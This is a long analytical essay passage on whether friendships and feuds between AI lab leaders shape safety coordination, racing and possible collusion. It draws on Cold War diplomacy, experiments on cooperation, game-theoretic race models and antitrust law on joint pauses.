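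Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and pledged that neither side would seek military superiority. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that nothing had changed in the military confrontation, but that he saw a turning point in relations. The following January, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed the plan as propaganda, although Reagan welcomed it, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2016). Gorbachev heard mostly the dismissal, and his circle felt that the Americans had not reciprocated his gesture.

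He still made a concession later in 1986, when he told his negotiator at a conference on conventional forces in Stockholm to accept inspections on Soviet soil. The General Staff, the defense ministry and the KGB all opposed this, and the head of the General Staff accused the negotiator of treason.

At Reykjavik that October, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Reagan would not give up developing and testing his planned missile shield, but the two men were still friendly. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* (2018) quotes an American record in which Reagan imagines them returning to Iceland in ten years, when he would be "a very old man". Gorbachev went home saying that he could work with Reagan. He now thought the president's motives were peaceful, though he believed the hawks in Washington still wanted superiority.

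Gorbachev then made three concessions in 1987. In February he stopped making a missile treaty conditional on limits to the shield. In June he accepted inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and in July he offered to remove shorter-range missiles too, in Asia as well as Europe. The Americans offered nothing equivalent. But Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser, later recalled three rules the Americans had followed: they would not try to undermine the Soviet system, would keep talking about arms despite other quarrels, and would not gloat over Soviet concessions. Wheeler and his co-authors think this restraint was enough to convince Gorbachev that Washington would not exploit him.

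AI companies could easily copy the rule against gloating, but in early 2026 Altman called an Anthropic Super Bowl advertising campaign "clearly dishonest".

There are at least two explanations for the treaty other than the relationship. The Soviet economy was failing, so any leader might have had to cut military spending. And the new American missiles could hit command posts in Moscow without warning, which The Foreign Service Journal (2020) gives as a reason the Soviets came to want a ban. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness mattered, but argue that it did not dictate Gorbachev's choices. His closest competitors for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, faced the same economy and would probably have been more confrontational.

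That answer shows that it mattered who led the Soviet Union, but not that trust in Reagan mattered, since Gorbachev held many of his new ideas about security before the two became close. The one-sided concessions don't settle the question either, because a weak and frightened country would also concede more than it got.

The better evidence is about timing. Chernyaev said that Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in private as he had before Reykjavik, and the concessions on missiles came soon after that summit. Memories of these events can be too rosy, though. In his memoirs Gorbachev called an April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a "milestone", but at the time he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new. Trust probably made the treaty come sooner and made Gorbachev more willing to go first. Wheeler and his co-authors believe there would have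 been no treaty without it, but that is much harder to know.

Their argument about inspections is more persuasive. Inspectors see things a country would rather hide, so accepting them requires some confidence that the other side will not abuse the access. Labs that let outsiders examine their unreleased models face a similar risk. American officials had long seen verification (checking by inspection or measurement that a promise is being kept) as a substitute for trust, but if Wheeler and his co-authors are right, rivals with no trust at all may be unable to agree on inspections. They also concede that Reagan and Gorbachev could not have won over the doubters in their own governments without inspections. The National Security Archive (2019) describes the treaty's verification rules as groundbreaking, and the treaty remained in force until August 2019, long after both men had left office.

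Some leaders have reached agreements without any such bond. Janice Gross Stein, one of the reviewers in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, cites Egypt and Israel. President Anwar Sadat and Prime Minister Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely, but Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem persuaded most senior Israelis that he wanted peace, and the treaty that followed has lasted for decades. Wheeler replies that Begin himself was not persuaded and that the treaty required American mediation. If so, the case doesn't contradict his claim about how leaders read signals, but it also means that a good mediator can sometimes make up for the lack of a bond.

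Donald Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un are the opposite case. They praised each other warmly in 2018, and Trump said that he trusted Kim, but their second summit failed and North Korea resumed missile tests. Wheeler suggests that one or both may have been faking the bond to get a better deal. That doubt applies to any public show of trust, including Amodei's at Davos. *Social bonding in diplomacy*, a later paper by Holmes and Wheeler (2019), develops a model from the work of the sociologist Randall Collins, who thought that bonds form when people are physically together, exclude outsiders, focus on the same thing and share a mood. A conference stage does not exclude outsiders, which is another reason to discount shows of trust made there.

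### What talking does in experiments

Summits are rare, and no two are alike. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on the simpler question of whether people cooperate more after they talk. They usually have people play a social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma, for small sums of money, and let only some of the players talk beforehand. Talking should make no difference if players care only about money, because nothing enforces a promise.

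In 1995 David Sally reviewed 35 years of social dilemma experiments and found that communication raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found an average effect of *d* = 1.01, where *d* is the difference in average cooperation between people who could communicate and people who could not, measured in standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84% of those who could not.

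Balliet reports that face-to-face discussion had an effect size of 1.21, compared with 0.46 for written messages. On the same bell-curve assumption, the average person would rank above 89% of the silent group after a conversation and above 68% after exchanging notes. Leaders who communicate mainly through essays, lawyers and posts on X are therefore using the weaker method. Holmes and Wheeler's *Interpersonal Diplomacy* (2026) explores whether letters and video calls can reproduce some of the effects of meeting in person.

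For comparison, *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 results, put the effect of rewards at 0.51 and of punishments at 0.70. The two reviews cover different experiments, so this doesn't prove that communication works better than punishment. But *Institutions and cooperation*, a later review of six decades of research, also found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation most. Balliet found that communication helped more in larger groups, which is encouraging because at least five companies would have to agree.

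Wheeler would expect talking to help because it brings people closer together. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tries to separate that explanation from two others: that talking lets people make promises they feel bound by, and that it lets them judge whether a partner is the cooperative type. In the experiment, face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. About 74% of that increase came from players judging their partner's type and acting on what they had learned.

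This supports the view that relationships matter, but in a less idealized form than Wheeler's. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, who edited the Cold War summit transcripts, likewise describe the meetings as a process of learning on both sides, according to the National Security Archive (2016). If conversation works mainly by providing information, it should help strangers most. Altman and Amodei worked together for years, and each already has a firm opinion about what type the other is, which another meeting might confirm.

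There are other reasons not to expect a 56-point gain from having lab leaders meet in person. The volunteers had little history with one another, little money at stake and no investors to answer to. Lab leaders might be less willing to keep a promise that could ruin their company than the volunteers were to keep one that cost them a few dollars.

### How feuds get in the way

A feud does more than remove the possible benefits of a friendship. Its simplest effect is that people who loathe each other avoid meeting, so they never get the evidence that might change their minds. In one of Wheeler's cases, President Barack Obama reached out to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2009. The two never met or formed a bond, but their governments concluded a nuclear agreement six years later through negotiators who did meet. A feud between leaders does less damage if their deputies are free to talk.

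Hostility also affects how leaders interpret each other's behavior. The political scientist Ole Holsti described an "inherent bad faith" model, in which people attribute an enemy's bad actions to its character and its good actions to circumstances. Such a belief is almost impossible to disprove. In the early 1980s, some American officials assumed that the Soviet Union cheated on treaties, and took evidence of compliance as a sign that the Soviets were hiding the cheating well. If a lab's leaders think this way about a competitor, they will see even its real sacrifices for safety as marketing.

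People bring the same suspicion to proposals, rating them lower because an adversary made them. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger named this effect reactive devaluation. In an early experiment, Stillinger, Ross and colleagues told American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to Reagan, 90% thought it favored the United States or was even-handed, compared with 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to Gorbachev.

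Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan written by Israel. Those who thought it came from the Palestinians rated it less favorably than those who thought it came from their own government. In a further study, both Jewish and Arab Israelis rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. Jewish hawks also thought that a proposal from their own dovish government was bad for Jews and good for Arabs. So people can devalue an offer from their own side if they think its author is too soft, and a chief executive who negotiates a deal with a rival may meet this reaction from employees.

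Some of this discounting is sensible. An adversary has reason to propose terms that favor itself, so knowing who proposed a plan helps people judge what may be hidden in it. The effect is a problem when people reject terms they would have been happy to write themselves. Reactive devaluation could make it harder for Altman, Amodei and Hassabis to agree on who should oversee outside testing, although Musk's praise for Hassabis's plan shows that the effect isn't inevitable.

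Feuds may also make people reckless. Gavin Kilduff, who studies management at New York University, distinguishes rivalry from ordinary competition. Rivals have a history with each other, and beating this particular opponent matters more to them than the prize alone would justify. A 2018 study by To, Kilduff and colleagues found that American football teams playing a rival were more likely to gamble on keeping the ball when the cautious choice was to kick it away. In a laboratory experiment, volunteers who faced a rival were more physically aroused and took more risks. Kilduff's work suggests that rivalries grow between similar opponents who meet often in close contests, which is a fair description of OpenAI and Anthropic. But football teams are supposed to try to beat each other, and a reckless play doesn't endanger the league, so we can only guess whether executives would gamble in the same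 way with a dangerous model.

Wille, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *New Perspectives on Trust in International Conflicts*, argue that opponents who deal with a conflict successfully can form a bond by doing so. Both sides handled the negotiated split at OpenAI in 2020 in a fairly orderly way, but they did not form a bond as a result.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Two episodes seem to show the feud between Altman and Amodei affecting what their companies did. The test in each case is whether two companies run by strangers would have done the same.

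In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, according to four people who spoke to Reuters for *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Reuters concludes that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the intense rivalry between the companies.

According to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), the company's founders had kept Claude from the public because they were afraid of starting a race. If Altman did not know this, OpenAI may have hurried to beat a competitor that had no immediate plans to launch. In an assurance game, a mistake like that is enough to start a race. On the relationship view, a phone call from Amodei might have prevented it, if the two men had been on good enough terms for such a call and Altman had believed him.

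But almost any start-up would hurry if it learned that a competitor was about to launch a similar product. Google did much the same a few weeks later, when ChatGPT's success alarmed its managers and it announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Google's response can be explained without a falling-out between Pichai and Altman. Even friendly competitors don't usually tell each other their launch plans. And if Altman had learned that Anthropic was waiting, he might have seen a chance to get further ahead.

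Ordinary competition therefore explains the launch about as well as the feud does. It also explains a pattern that Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, described to Reuters. He called the contest "all-out war" and said that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet on OpenAI to follow soon, and vice versa. The feud may have led the companies to give up a few days or weeks of caution in 2022, but no one can tell from the launch alone. A better test would compare how quickly OpenAI responds to Anthropic's releases with how quickly it responds to equally threatening ones from Google.

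### The Pentagon dispute

The feud played a larger role in the dispute of early 2026. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about limits on military use of Anthropic's models, including for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They failed to reach a deal, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk". OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei then called OpenAI's account of its agreement "safety theater" and many of Altman's statements "straight up lies" (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*).

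This was an opportunity for safety coordination. If the main labs had all insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have found it harder to replace the one that refused. A common position would have required Anthropic to believe that OpenAI would turn down a valuable customer, and OpenAI to believe the same of Google and xAI.

Competition can explain OpenAI's decision to sign without any feud. A large customer had just lost a supplier, and any company that turned the work down could expect a competitor to take it. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, and a better relationship between Altman and Amodei might not have changed the result.

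Amodei's reaction is harder to explain by competition alone. He wrote the memo for his own staff, so it is more likely than an advertisement to show what he thought, though he may also have wanted to keep up morale or stop people leaving for OpenAI. He called OpenAI's messaging "an example of who they really are". Holsti described almost exactly this reasoning, in which a rival's bad behavior is taken to reveal its character. Amodei could still have been right about the agreement. The test would be whether he would have judged the same terms as harshly if a company whose leader he liked had signed them.

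Goldman asks how much cooperation on safety anyone can expect when the leaders of the two most influential labs so obviously cannot get along. Yet she reports that the two companies had at times tested each other's models. She also reports that Anthropic had recently dropped its promise to hold back a new model unilaterally if it did not yet know how to make the model safe, which she blames on competitive pressure. That pressure came from the whole industry. On this evidence, the feud makes it harder to agree on things that require trusting what the other side says about itself, such as a shared position toward a customer. It has had less effect on testing, because each side can look at the results.

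### When a trusted leader is not in control

Even a leader whom a rival trusts completely may be unable to deliver what they promise, as happened between India and Pakistan in 1999.

Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, did not bond at their first two formal meetings, but they did at the third, a private lunch during the United Nations General Assembly in September 1998. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons that spring. In February 1999 Vajpayee traveled to Lahore. Wheeler analyzes the trip as a "leap of trust" in *I Had Gone to Lahore With a Message of Goodwill*. The two leaders signed a declaration committing their countries to measures to reduce nuclear risk, and agreed to speed up secret talks about Kashmir, which both countries claim.

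In May, Pakistani forces crossed the line that divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil, and started the worst fighting between the two countries since 1971. The army chief, Pervez Musharraf, had already been preparing the operation when Sharif met Vajpayee. *Remembering Lahore and Kargil* (Farooq and Wheeler, 2014) explains that accounts differ on what Sharif knew. Musharraf said he had briefed the prime minister several times, but Sharif said he knew nothing. A third version is that Sharif approved some extra pressure in Kashmir without realizing that the army planned an invasion.

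Vajpayee never publicly accused Sharif of betraying him, which Farooq and Wheeler regard as perhaps the best argument in Sharif's favor. If Vajpayee's silence reflected what he believed, he may have judged Sharif's intentions correctly, but India still ended up at war.

Wheeler replies that trusting someone involves judging their capacity as well as their intentions and integrity. In the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, he calls the risk that a partner lacks capacity "capacity vulnerability". In one version, a leader believes a partner is sincere but doubts that the partner can deliver. Gorbachev worried about this in 1987, when scandal and the loss of the Senate had weakened Reagan. At Lahore the bond between the leaders was real, but Sharif could not get his own army to share it.

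The reply is fair, but it is a large concession. If capacity is part of trustworthiness, a leader can't establish that a rival is trustworthy just by getting to know them, because the answer depends partly on people other than the rival. The other reviewer, Keren Yarhi-Milo, pointed out that Wheeler has no complete account of how trust spreads from two leaders to their institutions. Wheeler agrees, and calls this problem the "holy grail" of his field.

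His cases do suggest the practical step of helping a trusted partner persuade the doubters at home. Sharif had agreed to go ahead on nuclear risks without first seeing progress on Kashmir, and India gave him nothing in return. An Indian official later conceded Farooq and Wheeler's point: "He had nothing to show for it to a sceptical army." For a lab leader, the equivalent of the army might be investors, a co-founder or the researchers who want to train the next model. Brockman, for instance, would need a reason to go along with a slowdown that Altman had promised, such as evidence that competitors were slowing down too.

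Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October. Nearly three years later, India still felt unable to trust him because of Kargil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2002). The nuclear measures that Sharif and Vajpayee signed at Lahore outlasted their friendship. They survived the war and the coup, and were still in place when Farooq and Wheeler wrote in 2014.

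## The view that incentives matter more than personalities

The nuclear measures from Lahore may have lasted because India and Pakistan both wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, whoever governed them. Some observers explain the behavior of AI companies in the same way. They think the leaders' friendships and feuds make little difference, because almost anyone in these jobs would end up racing. Their argument has three premises:

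1. Falling behind is costly. A lab that loses its place at the frontier also loses customers, researchers and the money to train its next model.
2. Promises to slow down are hard to check, because a rival can keep training a model in secret.
3. Investors and governments punish restraint. A lab that slows down will find it harder to raise money or win official support, and its leader may lose the job.

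If all three are true, a cautious leader can only race, fall behind or make way for someone who will race. This applies mainly to the pace of development. Sharing a warning sets a lab back much less, so leaders have more freedom to do it.

### From states to AI labs

The argument derives from one that Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made about states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from each other, so each has to protect itself. States that neglect this suffer, and the rest copy whatever works. Waltz thought this explained why countries with very different rulers and ideologies behave so similarly. He borrowed the reasoning from economics, in which a firm that ignores its competitors goes bankrupt whatever its owner is like, so applying it to AI labs returns it to its original use with companies.

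But unlike states, companies have a government above them that can enforce a limit and punish cheats. Labs would be stuck in the way Waltz thought states were only if their governments were unwilling to step in, perhaps because the governments were racing each other too.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same trap in AI, in which one company cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner and the others cut theirs to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but investing less in safety than they would like. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that competition can produce this race to the bottom even if nobody intends it. People who object can leave, but that may only make the remaining staff more willing to race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI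 was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this argument with a model of three identical labs, so its results don't depend on who runs each lab. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning the market but raises the risk of catastrophe for all three. In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit, chosen for the labs' joint benefit, would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

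The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition to the level that makes the labs race that fast. The model can therefore estimate how much a common limit would help if competition is that strong, but it can't show that competition is why real labs race. If a feud made two labs go faster, the extra speed would appear in the model as stronger competition.

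### Money and the race with China

Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.96 billion. The company needs to keep growing fast to pay for these commitments, and it warns in its prospectus that competitors could gain an edge by developing models faster. But Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand even before the share sale, so a pause of a few months would be unlikely to bankrupt the company, though a slowdown lasting years might.

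OpenAI has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and will probably do so in 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Altman said in September that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". At about that time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). While the company stays private, Altman does not have to worry about how its share price will react to safety decisions, but private investors who pay that much also expect growth.

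Investors seem to dislike the idea of a slowdown. Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for one, and Altman and Musk supported him within a day or so. AI stocks fell that week, as Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin also cited a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so the harm from a slowdown would extend well beyond the labs. On November 5 the Nasdaq had its worst day in 19 months, after election results made investors fear tighter limits on AI, especially on building data centers.

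Yet investors did not punish Anthropic for Amodei's essay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might discount the shares because the company must legally balance profit against its mission. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold the shares in November for $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and that they closed 17% higher on the first day. This is only weak evidence that shareholders would accept a real slowdown, because Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down and Anthropic had not promised to do so alone.

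The American and Chinese governments both opposed the idea in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage, and told the audience over the speaker that Amodei's words "won't stop our progress". China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", and Chinese observers suspected an attempt to protect a shrinking American lead, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). So each government's refusal gives the other a reason to refuse.

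At the White House on September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that provides for safety controls and outside audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

### Why friendship isn't enough in a single round

If two labs play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier only once, each leader would gain by racing, even if the two are close friends and each is certain the other will pace. The exception is a leader who values a point for the rival at least a quarter as much as a point of their own.

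The amount of concern required rises quickly with the prize. If the payoff for racing against a pacer were 8, a leader would have to value the rival company's success as highly as their own company's. If it were 10, they would have to value it one and a half times as highly. Few friends care that much about each other's success, and a chief executive who cared that much about a rival's would be a poor choice to run the company. The true prize could easily be this large if the first lab to automate its own research takes most of the market.

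### Cooperating without affection

Coordination has better prospects if labs face the same choice again with each new model. Suppose each lab paces as long as the other does, but races forever once it catches the other cheating. Let *δ* be the value of the next round as a share of the present one. A lab that cheats gains 1 point now (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 points in every later round (2 instead of 4). The present value of those losses is 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + 2*δ*³ + … = 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). The threat of racing deters cheating if this total is at least 1, so *δ* must be at least one-third.

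That requirement is not very demanding, because a company that discounts future profits by 10% a year values a round six months away at about 95% of the present one. The threat to race is also believable, because a lab whose rival will race forever does best by racing too. Neither point depends on the leaders liking each other or thinking each other honest.

Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes truces between enemy soldiers in the trenches of the First World War. The same units often faced each other for months, and many soldiers avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. They retaliated when it didn't. The truces broke down when commanders ordered raids. Labs might likewise reach an understanding that their governments then disrupt.

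The calculation assumes that each lab sees cheating as soon as it happens. If cheating goes undetected for two rounds, the cheater collects 5 twice before retaliation starts, and *δ* must be at least 58%. If it goes undetected for five rounds, *δ* must be at least 80%.

It also assumes that no lead is decisive. Suppose cheating once has a probability *q* of putting a lab permanently ahead, so that it gets 5 in every later round whatever its rival does. The condition becomes *δ*(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/3. If *q* is one-half, the next round must be worth at least two-thirds as much as the present one. If *q* is two-thirds or more, the threat fails no matter how patient the lab is. Leaders who expect AI to start improving itself soon may think *q* is high, which would give them reason to race even against a rival they were watching closely.

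With more than two labs, retaliation also can't be aimed only at the lab that cheated. If Google cheats and Anthropic responds by racing, OpenAI suffers too, even though it kept its word.

### How much room leaders have

The main reply to the structural view is that incentives limit the possible outcomes but do not settle which one occurs, since several may be stable and leaders help determine the result. Waltz himself accepted that structures only "shape and shove" states.

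Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this argument mathematically with two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is high, permanent racing is unstable, because the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, as in an assurance game.

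This middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* on a scale that measures the risk from racing. Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, so both outcomes are stable between 0.5 and 1 on this scale.

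The width of the range is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it grows as rivals do each other more damage. Fiercer competition here widens the range in which leaders' expectations matter. This is a problem for the structural view, which holds that fierce competition leaves leaders with no choice.

Even when racing is the better reply, it may not be better by much. In the same example, with the risk at 0.9 and a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 from racing at once and 0.3396 from holding back until the rival catches up, a difference of about 1.5%. A leader who cared even a little about the public might accept that loss. Fudenberg and Koh also note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took harm to others into account.

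Fudenberg and Koh's results look more hopeful than Gan's largely because the firms in their model respond to each other continuously and neither can win outright. Gan's labs each choose one level of research effort and keep to it, so none can retaliate. Real labs often respond late because their rivals use their best models internally before releasing them. When Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay, pacing in the middle range survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it.

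Leaders can change the incentives as well as respond to them, for example by letting such evaluators in. Lobbying can make the incentives worse. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company that helps defeat such rules is partly responsible for the race that follows.

The third premise is also weaker at some companies than at others. Shareholders cannot simply vote out Musk, Zuckerberg or Anthropic's founders. They can sell their shares, which can make it more expensive for the company to raise money, and employees paid in stock may leave. But a founder with voting control could withstand much of this pressure before giving way.

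### Telling the two views apart

Both views predict that labs will race when racing benefits them and nobody is checking, so more examples of racing won't show which view is right. Useful evidence would come from cases where the incentives stay the same while the people or their relationships change, or the reverse.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move forward 1 step, or unsafely and move 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice paid more right away but raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to develop unsafely if their opponent had just done so, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. Their general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict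 their choices.

This mostly favors the structural view, but players with identical incentives still made different first moves, and those who started with an unsafe move tended to keep playing unsafely. The findings come from exploratory analysis done after the data failed to support the planned hypotheses. The researchers also did not vary how well the players knew each other. A more direct test would repeat the game, with the same payoffs, for pairs of friends and pairs of enemies.

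A change of leader is the closest that real labs come to such an experiment. If Google's approach to pacing stays the same under Kavukcuoglu as it was under Hassabis, that would slightly support the structural view. But it would be only one case, and Hassabis is still at the company, so statistical studies of many leaders are a better guide.

Comparing Anthropic's cooperation with Google and with OpenAI doesn't show whether relationships or incentives matter more, because both views predict that Anthropic will cooperate more readily with Google. Amodei gets on with Hassabis and not with Altman, but Google also owns a stake in Anthropic that is worth more than $100 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun.

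Better monitoring would make the two views easier to test against each other. The structural view predicts that if evaluators could see every lab's training runs and report cheating within days, labs whose leaders hate each other would coordinate their pace of development about as readily as labs whose leaders are friends. If only the labs led by friends did so, relationships would matter even where cheating is easy to see.

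## The view that close ties between rivals are dangerous

In the two views described so far, an agreement between labs is desirable. But the payoffs in the earlier example included only what each lab gets, and left out the effects on customers, start-ups and the public. If labs each score 4 by pacing together, part of that score might come from higher prices or fewer competitors.

People who worry about closeness between AI leaders fear that friendly rivals might go easy on each other over prices or hiring, or keep quiet about each other's accidents. They might write safety rules that newcomers can't afford to meet. They might also decide in private how fast AI should advance, even though that affects everybody. None of this requires bad faith, because a leader who sincerely wants to slow down would also save money by doing so together with competitors.

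### Dinners, hotels and hiring

In November 1907, during a financial panic, U.S. Steel chairman Elbert Gary invited his competitors to dinner. He wanted to prevent the price war that usually followed a drop in demand. The steelmakers signed no agreement, but Gary said they had developed such "respect and affectionate regard" for one another that they felt more bound than they would by a contract. Prices held for more than a year, until smaller firms undercut them and U.S. Steel cut its own to match. The dinners later resumed and continued until 1911.

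That year the government sued to break up U.S. Steel. It lost 4–3 in the Supreme Court in 1920, partly because the majority thought a company that needed its competitors' help to hold up prices could not be a monopoly. Courts have since become much stricter about price agreements, and a host who tried the same thing today could go to prison.

The dinners are also evidence that relationships matter. No court will enforce a cartel's promises, so its members have to rely on trust and on catching cheats. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research in 2006 and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year. New competitors were a bigger problem than cheating. A pause among American labs would have the same weakness, since any lab outside it could catch up. The members would then want to restrain outsiders, and it would be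 hard to tell whether they wanted this for safety or for profit.

In *Friendships among Competitors in the Sydney Hotel Industry* (2000), Paul Ingram and Peter Roberts asked hotel managers which of their competitors were friends, then compared the answers with each hotel's revenue per available room. For a typical hotel, each friendship with a competitor was associated with about $268,000 more revenue a year. Hotels did better still when a manager's friends were also friends with each other.

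Some of the ways friendship between managers could raise a hotel's revenue are harmless. A full hotel can send extra guests to a friend's hotel, which also helps the guests. But friends can also compare notes on customers, so that a customer can no longer bluff one hotel with an invented quote from another, and they can press each other not to cut prices. The revenue figures don't show how much came from serving guests better and how much from charging them more. Managers may also prefer to befriend successful competitors, in which case friendship explains less of the difference in revenue. Friendships between lab leaders would also have both good and bad effects, because leaders who call each other about a dangerous model can easily go on to discuss launch dates.

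The closest precedent for AI involves some of the same companies. Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of Google, sat on Apple's board from 2006 to 2009, and the two companies had an understanding not to cold-call each other's employees. In March 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, emailed Schmidt to complain that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer. Google fired the recruiter, and Jobs replied with a smiley face. Schmidt had earlier told a colleague to share Google's do-not-call list verbally because he didn't want a paper trail that could get the company sued.

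The Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies in 2010. They settled by promising to stop, without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action against seven companies. Three settled for $20 million. Judge Lucy Koh rejected an offer of $324.5 million from the rest as too low, and approved $415 million in 2015. Together, the settlements came to about $6,800 per employee before legal fees.

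Friendship was only part of the reason for the understanding between Apple and Google over hiring. In 2005 Jobs had warned Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that hiring from one Apple team would mean "war". When Jobs proposed a similar arrangement to Palm, a smartphone maker, its chief executive, Ed Colligan, refused and told him it was probably illegal. The understanding with Google depended on its leaders staying on good terms with Jobs, whether or not they liked him. AI labs bid against each other for a small number of researchers, so they would gain even more than Apple and Google did from agreeing to limit hiring from each other. A joint slowdown might bring some of that gain without anyone mentioning pay, because labs that train fewer models need fewer people.

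There is less evidence on whether friends shield each other from scrutiny. OpenAI and Amodei's departing group made a non-disparagement deal, and the public learned most of what Amodei thought about OpenAI's safety practices only years later, from journalists. Musk's lawsuit, by contrast, put Brockman's private journal in front of a jury. Enemies exaggerate, but they have a reason to look for and publish each other's failures. Google, however, would lose money on its stake in Anthropic if it exposed a serious fault in Claude.

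### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A case under it requires an agreement between separate companies that unreasonably restrains trade.

An agreement can violate antitrust law without being written or secret. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had joined a conspiracy by going along with a plan that each knew the others had been invited to join. But a lab that slows down on its own does not violate antitrust law. Neither does one that merely sees a rival slow down and does the same, since courts don't treat this kind of tacit coordination as an agreement, according to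 *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts would normally apply the rule of reason to sharing a warning or testing a competitor's model. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause is at much greater risk of per se condemnation because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

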